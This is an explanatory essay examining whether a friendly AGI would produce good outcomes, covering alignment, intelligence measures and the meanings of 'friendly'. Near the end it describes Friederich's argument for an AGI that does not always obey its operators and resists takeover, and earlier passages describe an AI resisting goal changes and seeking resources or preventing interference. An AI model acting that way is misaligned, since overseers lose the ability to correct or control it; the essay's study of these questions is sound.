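# Whether a friendly artificial general intelligence would produce good outcomes, and what "good outcome" means

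## The claim about friendly AI and the ideas behind it

Friendly artificial intelligence, or friendly AI, is a hypothetical advanced AI system that reliably benefits people. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a near-book-length account of how one might design such a system, popularized the term. Later writers in this tradition have mostly written about how an advanced AI could turn out hostile or indifferent to people, and how to prevent that. Many of them also claim that if an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual tasks a person can, were well designed and friendly, the results would be far better than people now expect.

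Yudkowsky wrote that the benefits of friendly AI could be "arbitrarily large", depending on how powerful the system was. The wiki of LessWrong, a web forum where much of this discussion took place, refers to "an unimaginably good future". Luke Muehlhauser and the philosopher Nick Bostrom were a little more restrained in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, writing that a friendly AI might avert catastrophe and also do "enormous good". The examples given by writers in this group tend to be the end of disease, safety from nuclear war, and richer and more meaningful lives.

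### Two claims that sound similar

The claim is conditional and concerns what would happen if a friendly AGI existed. It doesn't imply that anyone is likely to build one, or that AI will go well without special effort to make it friendly, though people often interpret it in one of these ways. Similarly, a person can think that a cure for Alzheimer's disease would be wonderful, that no laboratory is close to one, and that most candidate drugs would do harm.

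Yudkowsky calls one version of this mistake the "giant cheesecake fallacy", which is to assume that an AI will do something because it can. In his example, someone reasons that a superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, so the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes. This reasoning doesn't show why the system would have that goal. LessWrong's wiki applies the same caution to friendly AI, because an AI that could create a superb future would not necessarily use its abilities to do so.

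The difference matters in practice because some people treat the conditional as a forecast and plan around it. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) discusses the argument that humanity should accept more climate change in the short term in order to develop superintelligence, which will then supposedly solve climate change. Besides the conditional, that argument requires a good chance that a friendly system will arrive in time. The paper concludes that there is too little reason to think a superintelligence able to solve major human problems is close enough to justify accepting the extra climate change. It also doubts the benefits themselves, but someone who fully believed in them could still accept the objection about timing.

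### The basic notions

Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* essentially defines a superintelligence as a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. People usually make the claim about friendly *AGI*, but it is much more persuasive when applied to superintelligence. A single system that only matched a capable person would be like one extra colleague, which people wouldn't expect to transform the world.

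Writers move so easily from AGI to superintelligence because they expect the step to be short. *The Problem*, an essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, gives the usual reasons. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, while the birth canal limits the size of human brains. An AI might also help to redesign itself, then use the improvement to do the next redesign better. As a minimum, MIRI pictures a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times normal speed, which comes to about two hundred years of scientific progress a week. MIRI grants that waiting for experiments would slow them down. It offers this picture as a reason for alarm, but the hopeful claim rests on much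 the same picture, with the scientists on humanity's side.

What a system does with such abilities depends on what it aims at. The standard way to write down an aim is a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent rarely knows exactly what an action will lead to, so it multiplies each outcome's number by the probability of that outcome and adds up the results. The sum is the action's expected value:

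EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is the action, *o* runs over the possible outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and U(o) is the number assigned to that outcome. An ideal agent picks the action with the highest sum.

Suppose a system has to choose between two medicines. The safe one has a 90 percent chance of a modest benefit worth 10 and otherwise does nothing, so its expected value is 9. The risky one has an even chance of a cure worth 30 or injuries worth −20, so its expected value is 5. The system picks the safe medicine. If its utility function ignored injuries, the −20 would become 0 and the risky medicine's expected value would rise to 15. The system would then pick the risky medicine, even though its forecasts had not changed and its arithmetic was correct.

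The example also shows the difference between an intended goal (what the designers, or humanity, would want the system to pursue) and an actual goal (what the system in fact pursues). MIRI describes two ways for them to come apart. Developers may choose the wrong goal, for instance by forgetting about injuries; researchers call the task of avoiding this *outer alignment*. Or developers may choose a fine goal and fail to get it into the system, which is the problem of *inner alignment*. MIRI considers the inner problem more fundamental at present, because developers do not write goals into modern AI systems line by line. They train the systems, and the goals that come out need not be the ones they trained for. (So the utility function is an idealisation here. Nobody can open up a present-day system and read one off.)

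All of this assumes that a very capable system could have a bad goal. The general form of that assumption is the orthogonality thesis, which states that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. Bostrom formalised it in "The Superintelligent Will", and Armstrong defended a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*. Armstrong's first step is to show that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as physically possible machines and as theoretical constructions such as AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that no real computer could run. A small-scale example is the chess program Stockfish, which MIRI uses to illustrate goal-directed behaviour. Stockfish adapts its moves but always tries to win, and greater skill at chess does not change that goal.

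Some philosophers reject the thesis because they think any truly rational agent would be benevolent. On this view, a sufficiently intelligent AI would be friendly even if nobody had made it so. If they are right, the word "friendly" adds nothing to the claim, and the idea that AI will go well by default is much more plausible. Most writers on friendly AI think they are wrong, so the claim specifies that the AI is friendly.

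But the thesis is weaker than people on either side sometimes suggest. It is about which minds can exist, not which ones developers will build, and it allows for a superintelligence devoted to human welfare just as much as for one devoted to paperclips. LessWrong's wiki concludes that the vast majority of possible superintelligences would be unfriendly, but this conclusion depends on a second premise, that almost any goal gives a system reasons to act in ways that endanger people, such as gathering resources or preventing interference. Even with that premise, the conclusion is only about what share of possible systems would be unfriendly. Developers do not pick a system at random, and people in the field disagree about how far developers' efforts shift the odds.

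### From friendly AI to alignment

Yudkowsky and two donors founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's stated purpose from 2000 to 2006 was "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In April 2001, Yudkowsky told a mailing list in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* that his subpaper on friendliness, originally meant to be small, was now more than twice as long as the rest of the work it belonged to.

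The version Yudkowsky launched that June defined friendly AI as "the production of human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by systems advanced enough to make real-world plans. The definition covers a system's behaviour but doesn't specify its internal workings. It also has to hold however far the system advances beyond the human level, so he ruled out any design that depends on keeping the AI unintelligent or misinformed. He would briefly summarise friendliness as "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but warned that this summary makes sense to other people and would mean little to an AI early in its development.

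Early work on friendly AI was confident. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), the institute's short introduction to the subject, estimated that making an AI friendly would take little effort compared with building one at all. It gave the example of an AI whose one absolute goal is to paint cars green. The AI would resist being switched to red, because painting cars red doesn't serve its current goal. The paper proposed that an AI should instead treat its goals as uncertain, as its best estimate of what the programmers meant, so that it would take their corrections as new information about the goal.

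According to LessWrong, "AI alignment" replaced the older term from around 2015. LessWrong's *AI alignment* explains the new term by comparing it to pointing a rocket in the right direction. In this comparison, "control problem" suggests that the rocket is already pointing the wrong way. "AI safety" makes safety sound like an optional extra, whereas engineers have no separate theory of how to build bridges that stay up. The page defines the field as the study of how to develop advanced machine intelligences "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world", and adds that "good" is a placeholder for complicated ideas still under debate.

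MIRI's outlook changed much more than the vocabulary did. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the institute reported that it had grown increasingly pessimistic about humanity solving the alignment problem in time, and that public communication and policy were now its top priority. In *The Problem* (2025), MIRI's research leadership put the chance of human extinction above 90 percent unless governments intervene aggressively and soon. The institute now thinks that work that looked like a modest addition in 2001 might take several generations of researchers.

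That figure is the considered judgement of a few people and isn't based on a model or dataset. The same essay quotes others who are worried and less certain. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, put the chance of an extinction-level catastrophe at 10 to 90 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, gave 10 percent over twenty years on one occasion and more than 50 percent with no time limit on another.

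MIRI still holds the conditional claim that a friendly superintelligence would produce good outcomes. It wants a halt until researchers know how to align a superintelligence, and in its January 2024 strategy update it still described its mission as making the long-term future go well. In 2022, Nate Soares, the institute's president, put the chance of utopia at 100 percent if people succeed in directing a superintelligence at humanity's ideal objectives. That number is not very informative, because the word "ideal" seems to exclude anything that could go wrong.

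Pessimists and optimists of this kind can both believe that the outcome depends entirely on alignment, with a superb future if it succeeds and the loss of everything if it fails. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes this view as common among people who expect superintelligence, and disputes it. The paper argues that AI rapidly speeding up its own progress would bring a range of disorienting developments, and that aligning AI is only part of preparing for them.

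### The argument in three lines

Stripped down, the case for the claim goes like this:

1. The system wants what is good.
2. It chooses better than people do.
3. So the result beats the best plan that people could have made.

"Wants" here means that the system steers towards certain outcomes. The argument does not depend on the system having human-like feelings or desires.

The reasoning does work when somebody specifies the terms. Yudkowsky imagines a planet where the side of the road people drive on is a bitter political issue, with the Dexters favoring the right and the Sinisters the left. Both parties ultimately want fewer traffic accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A friendly AI in charge of traffic would share this goal and be better than either party at finding out which side is safer, so it would do at least as well as the wiser party. Yudkowsky acknowledges that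 the case is artificial, since he could not think of any interesting real issue that people argue about entirely in such terms.

Outside that planet, each line depends on a word that still needs a definition. In the first line the word is "friendly", which is what "wants what is good" is supposed to mean. If a friendly AI is by definition one that produces good outcomes, as on LessWrong's wiki, then the premise already contains the conclusion. If it is one that means well, the claim could be false, because a well-meaning system can still fail. Both definitions also need to specify whom the AI is friendly to.

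The second line depends on what "intelligent" means. Stockfish makes better choices than any human, but only in chess. A system might outdo every engineer and still be no better than a thoughtful neighbour at judging what people will be glad of in thirty years. The second line holds only if the system is better at whatever the good outcome requires.

"Beats", in the third line, assumes a way of ranking outcomes. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, argues that people have a decent sense of what success would look like with today's AI systems, but would find it hard to give a real superintelligence sensible instructions, whether or not it would obey them. In the title's analogy, it is far from clear what humans who sincerely wanted to do right by ants ought to do, or how the ants could tell them. The third line also follows from the other two only if "good" and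 "beats" refer to the same ranking. A system that served the interests of every creature able to suffer might do that very well and still leave living people with less than they had planned for themselves. Whether that result beats the human plan depends on whose ranking one uses.

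## What "intelligent" means when the subject is outcomes

The second line of the argument, that the system chooses better than people do, requires a definition of intelligence based on choices and their results, not just on fast thinking or fluent conversation. Writers on AI have proposed several such definitions, which support quite different conclusions.

### Success across many environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and looked for common features. They then defined intelligence as the general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed that definition mathematically.

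In their setup, an agent acts and an environment responds with an observation and a reward. For example, the environment tosses two 50-cent coins each round, and the player guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess 1, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after some rounds and change the guess.

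Success in one game says little about general intelligence. Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, but Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until engineers reworked it. So Legg and Hutter add up an agent's results over a vast range of environments and call the total its universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

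- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.
- π (pi) is the agent, described by the probability of each action it might take, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, described by the probability of each observation and reward, given the same history.
- Σ means a sum over all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and that never pay more than 1 in total reward.
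- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives more weight to simpler environments. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

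Deep Blue scores very low on this measure. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward does better, because it can learn a little in almost any environment. AIXI, an ideal agent that no real computer could run, has the highest possible score.

Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to build a practical test. The weights also depend on which computer the programs are written for. If that computer has a built-in command for chess, chess becomes a very simple environment and gets a large weight. Legg and Hutter note that switching computers adds at most a fixed number of bits to K, which they expect to be small for reasonable machines. But a difference of 20 bits can change a weight by a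 factor of about a million, and Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is biased unless one restricts the choice of computer.

A bigger difficulty for the claim about friendly AI is that Υ covers an infinite range of environments, and people live in only one. A system could outscore humans by doing better at thousands of simple games and still be worse at running a hospital. Legg and Hutter wonder whether humans would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. The measure also takes the rewards as given, so an agent can earn a high score by being good at spreading malaria or at curing it.

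Even when the reward is settled, which agent does better can depend on when the reward is counted. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another earns 0.2 per round for 80 rounds of exploration and 1.0 per round after that. The first agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the second leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a time scale by treating it as part of each environment, but anyone who says that an AI "chooses better" still has to choose a time scale.

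Finally, an intelligent choice can turn out badly. In another of their examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks you, "Yes or no?" Each "yes" earns you the note. By the thirteenth note you have good reason to say yes, but the man has secretly decided to shoot you if you do. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still count "yes" as the intelligent answer, because intelligence means picking the action most likely to succeed given what you know. The second line of the argument should therefore be that results will be better on average, though any particular decision may still turn out badly.

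### Hitting a small target

Yudkowsky proposed a different measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). You list the possible outcomes, rank them by the agent's preferences, and count how many are at least as good as the one the agent reached. The smaller that group, the more impressive the result. With N outcomes in total and n of them at least as good as the result, the score in bits is:

OP = log₂(N / n)

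If there are 1,024 equally weighted outcomes and the agent reaches the best one, then N/n is 1,024 and the score is 10 bits, because 2^10 is 1,024. Reaching the eighth best would score 7 bits. Each extra bit means that half as many outcomes are at least as good as the one the agent reached.

The score's weakness is that it depends on how outcomes are counted. *How to measure optimisation power* gives a one-in-a-million result as 19.9 bits, then raises the question of what a million random tries would be. Suppose somebody splits each of the 1,023 worse outcomes above into 1,024 more finely described variants. The agent's score rises from 10 bits to almost 20, although the agent has done nothing new.

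One can reduce this problem by asking how likely such a good outcome would have been without the agent. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of several proposed measures, includes a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. If half of all patients recover from an illness untreated, a doctor whose patient recovers gets credit for one bit of optimisation, no matter how many ways there are to stay ill. This seems much more sensible, although someone still has to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

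But a score in bits gives only an outcome's rank in the agent's own preferences, so an AI devoted to paperclips could score as highly as one devoted to medicine. How much a high rank is worth also depends on how value is spread over the available options. If the 1,024 outcomes differ by a few pennies, an agent that gets 10 bits has gained a few pennies.

### What the argument needs

A weaker notion of intelligence suits the argument better. An agent counts as intelligent, relative to a particular observer and a given goal, if the observer cannot find an action expected to serve the goal better than the one the agent takes. The stock market has roughly this property for an ordinary investor. Share prices are often wrong, but the investor has no reliable way of knowing which ones are too low.

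This notion doesn't require the agent to be perfect, or to be good at every conceivable game. An agent can have it in one field and lack it in others, as Stockfish does in chess. It also doesn't require consciousness or human-like understanding. If people are the observers and the goal is a good one, it gives:

EV(a) ≥ EV(b), for every plan b that people could find

Here *a* is the system's action, and EV is expected value, based on the best available evidence. This is almost the third line of the argument, but it requires the system to be able to carry out the human plans or to let people do so. Letting people do so can matter because some plans are good partly because people carry them out. For example, a peace agreement that two countries negotiated themselves may last longer than an identical one that a machine wrote for them.

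The weaker notion does not imply that outcomes would be "far better". The formula uses ≥, so a system that always found exactly the best human plan would satisfy it. An unimaginably good future also requires a large gap between the best plan people could find and the best plan there is. Neither Υ nor a score in bits shows that this gap exists, since a high score on either is compatible with small gains in the actual world.

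### Many ways to be intelligent

Tanya de Villiers-Botha, a philosopher at Stellenbosch University, doubts that intelligence lies on a single scale. Her chapter *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* appears in *Computers with Salaries and Cemeteries*, a Springer collection on AI ethics. Her argument, in the draft she circulated before peer review, starts with animals.

Caterpillars, bats and chimpanzees have very different abilities, and each set serves its owner well enough in its own surroundings. De Villiers-Botha concludes that it makes more sense to think of many separate dimensions than of more or less intelligence overall. An extra ability is not always useful either. It may use up energy, or bring in so much information that the animal takes too long to sort through it. She also notes that if intelligence only means having goals and acting on them, then even a thermostat is intelligent.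 (This last point does little damage to Legg and Hutter, whose measure would simply give the thermostat a tiny score.)

Even within one skill, "better" can mean several things. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, uses the example of a baker, who might improve by baking a cake faster or by baking more cakes. Either improvement might be enough for a hospital kitchen, but if nobody has worked out a recipe, even a thousand fast bakers may produce only bad cakes.

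On the many-dimensions view, a smarter system is not necessarily better at everything. This does not refute the argument, because the weaker notion only requires the system to be at least as good as people on each dimension that the outcome depends on. But failure on one of those dimensions can undermine success on the others. A system might design an excellent vaccine and manufacture it cheaply, but if it misjudges why people refuse vaccines, many of the doses will go unused.

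De Villiers-Botha then presents enthusiasts with a dilemma. A system with the greatest possible ability on every dimension might solve any problem that has a solution, but nobody knows how to build one, and it might need so much computation that its answer to climate change would come too late. A more limited system could work on human time scales, but developers might limit it by removing an ability it needed to solve the problem.

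The first half of the dilemma is persuasive about maximal intelligence, but the hopeful claim doesn't require maximal intelligence. She is more tentative about the second half. Problems like climate change persist partly because many parties would have to act against their short-term interests. A solution would have to work, be morally acceptable to everyone, and be affordable in time. She points out that no such solution may exist, though she allows that a limited system might find a cheap and easy one. The chapter therefore gives good reasons not to count on a rescue, but it doesn't show that a friendly superintelligence would fail to help.

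She also draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett to argue that a system able to solve problems people can't would need the freedom to set its own goals, and might then set harmful ones. Her example is that humans can override the goals evolution gave them. If she is right, the first two lines of the argument conflict, because whatever makes the system better at choosing would also make it less reliably friendly. Stockfish, by contrast, picks its own intermediate goals, such as trapping a bishop, and still always plays to win. But that only shows that a narrow program can be free to choose intermediate goals without being free to change its final one, and we don't yet know whether the same holds for more general systems.

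### Scoring AI systems on human abilities

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) remarks that AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without using the research on human intelligence tests. An exception is Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, who call a system an AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They break this down into ten abilities, using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from over a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI. They scored two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

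| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These results support one of de Villiers-Botha's claims about AI systems, that skill in one area, such as fluent language, does not guarantee skill in another. GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing but none for storing long-term memories. However, such gaps can close quickly, as they did in mathematics and reasoning. Most of her evidence of AI systems' deficits dates from 2019 to 2024, and newer systems have overtaken even GPT-5, so that evidence is a poor guide to the systems of 2026. Her point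 that nobody has a good theory of which abilities occur together is more durable.

The total can also mislead. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights because a system that cannot retain anything new can still collect points for being fast. With full marks on the other nine abilities, it would score 90. Legg and Hutter had earlier worried that a computer given human tests might rely on special tricks for test questions and be nearly useless elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues try to guard against this by specifying kinds of task instead of a fixed set of questions, so that testers can keep using new questions.

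Even a perfect score would not show good judgement about what to aim for. The list includes planning, which Hendrycks and colleagues define as devising a sequence of actions to achieve a specific goal, but someone else has already supplied that goal. None of the ten abilities is choosing goals well. The nearest is probably theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and feel, which is as useful to a con artist as to a good nurse. The standard for comparison is also a well-educated adult, and well-educated adults disagree about what to aim for and often regret what they chose.

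Intelligence might not bring moral insight to an AI, even if clever people tend to see moral questions more clearly, because an AI might lack human emotions and a human upbringing. Some people expect that it would. Dung's *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* sets out their view with an example from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, and that most of the outstanding researchers in Germany and Austria soon left. Their leaving is weak evidence that intelligence gave them better morals, because many of them were Jewish and had lost their posts under the Nazis' racial laws.

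### Limits that intelligence does not remove

Some things remain hard to predict or control however intelligent an AI is. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, tiny errors in the starting measurements grow until they make the forecast useless. Legg and Hutter note that such systems can be extremely hard to compute, though not impossible in principle. In practice, the required precision rises rapidly with the length of the forecast. If errors double every two days, each additional twenty days of useful forecast requires measurements about a thousand times more precise, because ten doublings is roughly a factor of a thousand.

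*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) examines a separate problem, how missing data affects predictions and the choice of treatments. Suppose half of a group of patients took a drug and 60 percent of them recovered. Those who took it and recovered make up 30 percent of the whole group. The other half might all have recovered on the drug, or none of them might have, so if everyone had taken it, between 30 and 80 percent would have recovered. No amount of reasoning about these figures can narrow that range without more data or an assumption, such as that the two halves were alike.

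The paper supports Legg and Hutter's link between intelligence and good decisions, but rejects their use of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. If a simple explanation and a complicated one both fit the medical records, an agent that always acts on the simple one will sometimes give patients the wrong drug.

A randomised trial would help to settle the question, but finding out whether a treatment improves survival after five years takes at least five years. Suppose a research programme spends four years on thinking and six on three successive two-year trials. A system that thought instantly would still need six years for the trials. If it also chose so well that only one trial was necessary, it would need two years. Better judgement would then save four years, as much as instant thinking did, but it couldn't shorten the remaining trial.

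People who expect great things from friendly AI can accept all of this. A builder can make a roof that keeps the rain out without predicting the weather on a given day next year, and a person can balance a broom on one hand by correcting small errors, without forecasting its path. How much a superintelligence could improve outcomes depends on how far people currently are from the limits. In the game with two fair coins, a player who guesses at random wins a third of the time. A player who always guesses 1 wins half the time, and even a superintelligence could not do better.

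In medicine, people have sometimes been far below the ceiling. Smallpox killed people for centuries before Edward Jenner tested inoculation with cowpox in 1796, although cowpox had been on farms all along. A better chooser could have used it earlier and saved a vast number of lives. Nobody knows how many opportunities that large remain, and the easiest ones may be gone.

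## What "friendly" means, and friendly to whom

The first line of the argument, that the system wants what is good, rests on calling the system friendly. People in this field have used that word in at least four ways, which are easiest to tell apart with a human example. Someone who says that Dr Patel is a good doctor might mean any of these:

- Her patients get better (*result*).
- She cares about her patients' health (*motive*).
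- She does what her patients ask (*obedience*).
- She trained at a medical school that people trust to produce good doctors (*design*).

An AI could be friendly in one of these senses but not another, just as a doctor can meet one standard and fail the others. A doctor who cares a great deal may still misread an X-ray, and one who does whatever patients ask will prescribe opioids to addicts.

### Friendly by result

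If "friendly AI" means an AI that produces good outcomes, then a friendly AI would produce good outcomes by definition, but that doesn't help anyone decide which AI to build.

It also makes more sense to define friendliness by the results one should expect from a system, given what people know about it, than by its actual results. Suppose an AI's first act is to toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, the AI destroys humanity, and if it lands tails, the AI proves a famous mathematical conjecture. Either way, it then deletes itself. If the coin lands tails, the AI has done only good, but hardly anyone would call it friendly, because it was just as likely to kill everyone. A system that is friendly by this definition can still turn out badly through bad luck, so the claim becomes that a friendly system would *very probably* produce good outcomes.

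"Good" is also a weak requirement. An AI that proved the conjecture and did nothing else would meet it, because it would have benefited people slightly. Anyone who wants the definition to require results far better than people foresee has to add that too.

Whether an AI counts as friendly can also depend on when it is judged. Some systems, sometimes called "proto-friendly AI", might be dangerous at first and friendly later. An example is an AI that learns what people value partly by making mistakes. Suppose such a system has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in its first year, and is reliably beneficial after that if everyone survives. The claim that a friendly AI would produce good outcomes is true of this system in its second year, but anyone deciding whether to switch it on has to consider the risk in the first year too.

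### Doing without the word

People on LessWrong sometimes "taboo" a word by banning it from a discussion and saying what it stands for instead. The LessWrong post *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"* applies this to friendly AI, starting with a remark by Muehlhauser, then at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), that friendly AI "may be incoherent and impossible". The institute defined friendly AI as an AI whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to people. With that definition in place of the phrase, Muehlhauser would be suggesting that the idea of a beneficial AI may be incoherent, which he surely didn't mean.

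The post gives two more definitions. In a paper on oracle AI, meaning an AI that only answers questions, Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom described friendly AIs as "AI systems designed to be of low risk". Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon preferred "an AI with a stable, desirable utility function". Neither paper seemed to use its definition consistently. The oracle paper argued that anyone who could design a friendly oracle could probably design an ordinary friendly AI, and so wouldn't need the oracle. This makes sense if "friendly" means that the system has a safe goal, but not if it means low risk, since an oracle might be low risk only because it is locked up.

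The post gives a good reason to care about what "friendly" means. Nearly everyone agrees that AI should benefit people. If "friendly" then shifts from that meaning to an AI with a particular kind of utility function, they seem to have agreed to build one, although nobody has argued for it.

Muehlhauser replied with a hypothetical case in which a superintelligence can be made beneficial only through something like coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had matured further. If nobody can ever make sense of combining and extrapolating human values, friendly AI is then out of reach, even though everyone understands the wish for a beneficial one. A co-author of the oracle paper said he emphasised low risk because he thought the hard part was surviving superintelligence at all, and "all the nice stuff is easy to add on after that". That is a lot to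 assume in a definition, because a harmless system may not benefit anyone.

Another commenter suspected that the phrase existed to win people's agreement before they knew what it meant. This led to an argument about quicksort, a standard procedure for sorting a list. One commenter wrote that anyone who knew in full what friendly AI was would already have its source code, just as someone who knows in full detail what quicksort is can already write the program. Someone replied that this confuses a procedure with what people want from it, since you can want a fast way to sort a list without knowing of one.

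You can also want something that cannot exist. Programmers want a general method for working out whether any given program will eventually stop. They can specify its inputs and outputs exactly, but mathematicians have proved that no such method exists. Similarly, the result definition of friendly AI is a good way to state what people want, but it doesn't show that any possible system fits it, or that a particular system does.

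### Friendly by motive

Under the motive definition, an AI is friendly if it cares about people's good, at least in the minimal sense of steering towards it. The LessWrong post quotes Yudkowsky using the term in roughly this way in 2008, for "an AI created with specified motivations". Under this definition, the claim that a friendly AI would produce good outcomes could be false.

Suppose a rich orphan has a guardian who wants only what is best for her. He puts her whole inheritance into one company, which fails. He also keeps her at home with private tutors because he believes a good childhood is a safe one, and she grows up without friends. Better forecasting would have prevented the first mistake, and a superintelligence would presumably be good at forecasting. But the second mistake comes from his idea of what is good for her, so a more intelligent guardian with the same idea would still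 keep her at home, with better tutors and more protection.

Good motives lead to good results only if the system is also right about what is good for people. The motives also have to last, which is presumably why Muehlhauser and Salamon included the word "stable". A system that can redesign itself has many chances to change its motives.

It also matters whom the system cares about. A guardian devoted to one child might cheat the child's cousins to benefit that child. An AI that cared about all of humanity would have to weigh some people's interests against others', and it might still ignore animals, or digital minds if any turn out to be able to suffer.

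Someone might reply that a guardian with really good motives would know he could be wrong, and would ask the girl what she wanted. This would help a lot, and he would probably have found out about her lack of friends. But a twelve-year-old may also ask to quit school. The guardian then has to decide when to overrule her, and he has to rely on his own idea of what is good for her.

### Friendly by obedience

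Obedience avoids some of this difficulty because an obedient system doesn't need a theory of what is good for people. In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the usual definition of *intent alignment*, under which a system is aligned with its operators if it tries to do what they want.

Companies have good commercial reasons to build systems that do what customers ask, because customers pay for them. Training a system to write poems is also fairly easy, because people can supply examples and say which of two attempts they prefer. Training one to create a just society is harder, because nobody can supply thousands of worked examples.

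But an obedient system will also follow its owner's harmful orders. If a violent man orders one to find his former wife, who has gone into hiding, a perfectly obedient system will look for her, and a more capable one will find her sooner. Christiano has described alignment as perhaps the minimum one would want from an AI, which must also be reliable and able to understand what people mean. Ajeya Cotra, another researcher, argued in 2023 that people should stop using "aligned" as a synonym for "good", since even perfect alignment techniques wouldn't solve problems such as misuse and inequality.

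### Power in the hands of the operators

The philosopher Simon Friederich argues that obedience is itself a source of catastrophic risk. An obedient AGI would give the people who run it abilities far beyond any human's. A dictator could use it to watch the whole population, suppress opposition, and gain military superiority over other countries. If it also found ways to extend his life, the regime wouldn't have to choose a successor.

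Friederich worries that even if the first operators of an AGI were kind, and used it to end poverty or prevent pandemics, they and everyone who came after them would have to stay kind. He uses Bostrom's distinction between a transition risk, which people have to get through once, like crossing a minefield, and a state risk, which lasts as long as the situation does, like living beside a volcano. Disobedient AGI is mostly a transition risk, because the danger largely passes if researchers learn how to align such systems. Obedient AGI is a state risk, and Friederich thinks someone would almost certainly abuse it eventually.

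A simple calculation shows why time matters so much. If the chance of a catastrophic abuse is *p* each year, the chance of getting through *n* years without one is:

P(no abuse) = (1 − p)^n

If the risk stays at 1 percent a year, the chance of getting through a century is about 37 percent, and the chance of getting through a thousand years is less than 1 in 20,000. If the risk instead starts at 1 percent and halves every ten years, the chance of never having such a catastrophe is about 82 percent. Friederich's "almost certainly" therefore depends on people being unable to keep reducing the risk.

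Friederich considers several safeguards against the misuse of an obedient AGI. Rival operators could keep each other in check, much as nuclear powers do, but a hostile use of AGI, unlike a nuclear strike, could be secret and deniable. A ban on AGI would be hard to define and enforce, and it wouldn't stop developers in other countries. Democracies could instead restrict AGI to elected leaders and set strict rules for its use. But an obedient AGI would still obey a leader who broke the rules, like a police force that is loyal to the president rather than the law. These weaknesses are real, but a society could use several safeguards at once, and Friederich doesn't show that they would all fail together.

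Friederich's alternative is *symbiosis*. Developers would build AGI that supports human welfare and respects human rights, but does not always obey its operators and resists anyone who tries to take it over. It would be more like an institution than a tool. He compares it to a constitutional court and to universities, where academic freedom helps keep powerful people from using research for their own ends. In return, people would accommodate some of the system's own preferences, which he imagines might include having people cluster in big cities.

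One objection is that a superintelligent system with its own goals would eventually find ways to achieve them without people, and would then have no reason to continue the arrangement. Friederich has said he is very sympathetic to this objection, and he now thinks AGI development may have to slow down radically to go well. But slowing down would not settle who the operators are. Governments would probably set the terms of any pause, and an authoritarian government could take control of whatever project followed it.

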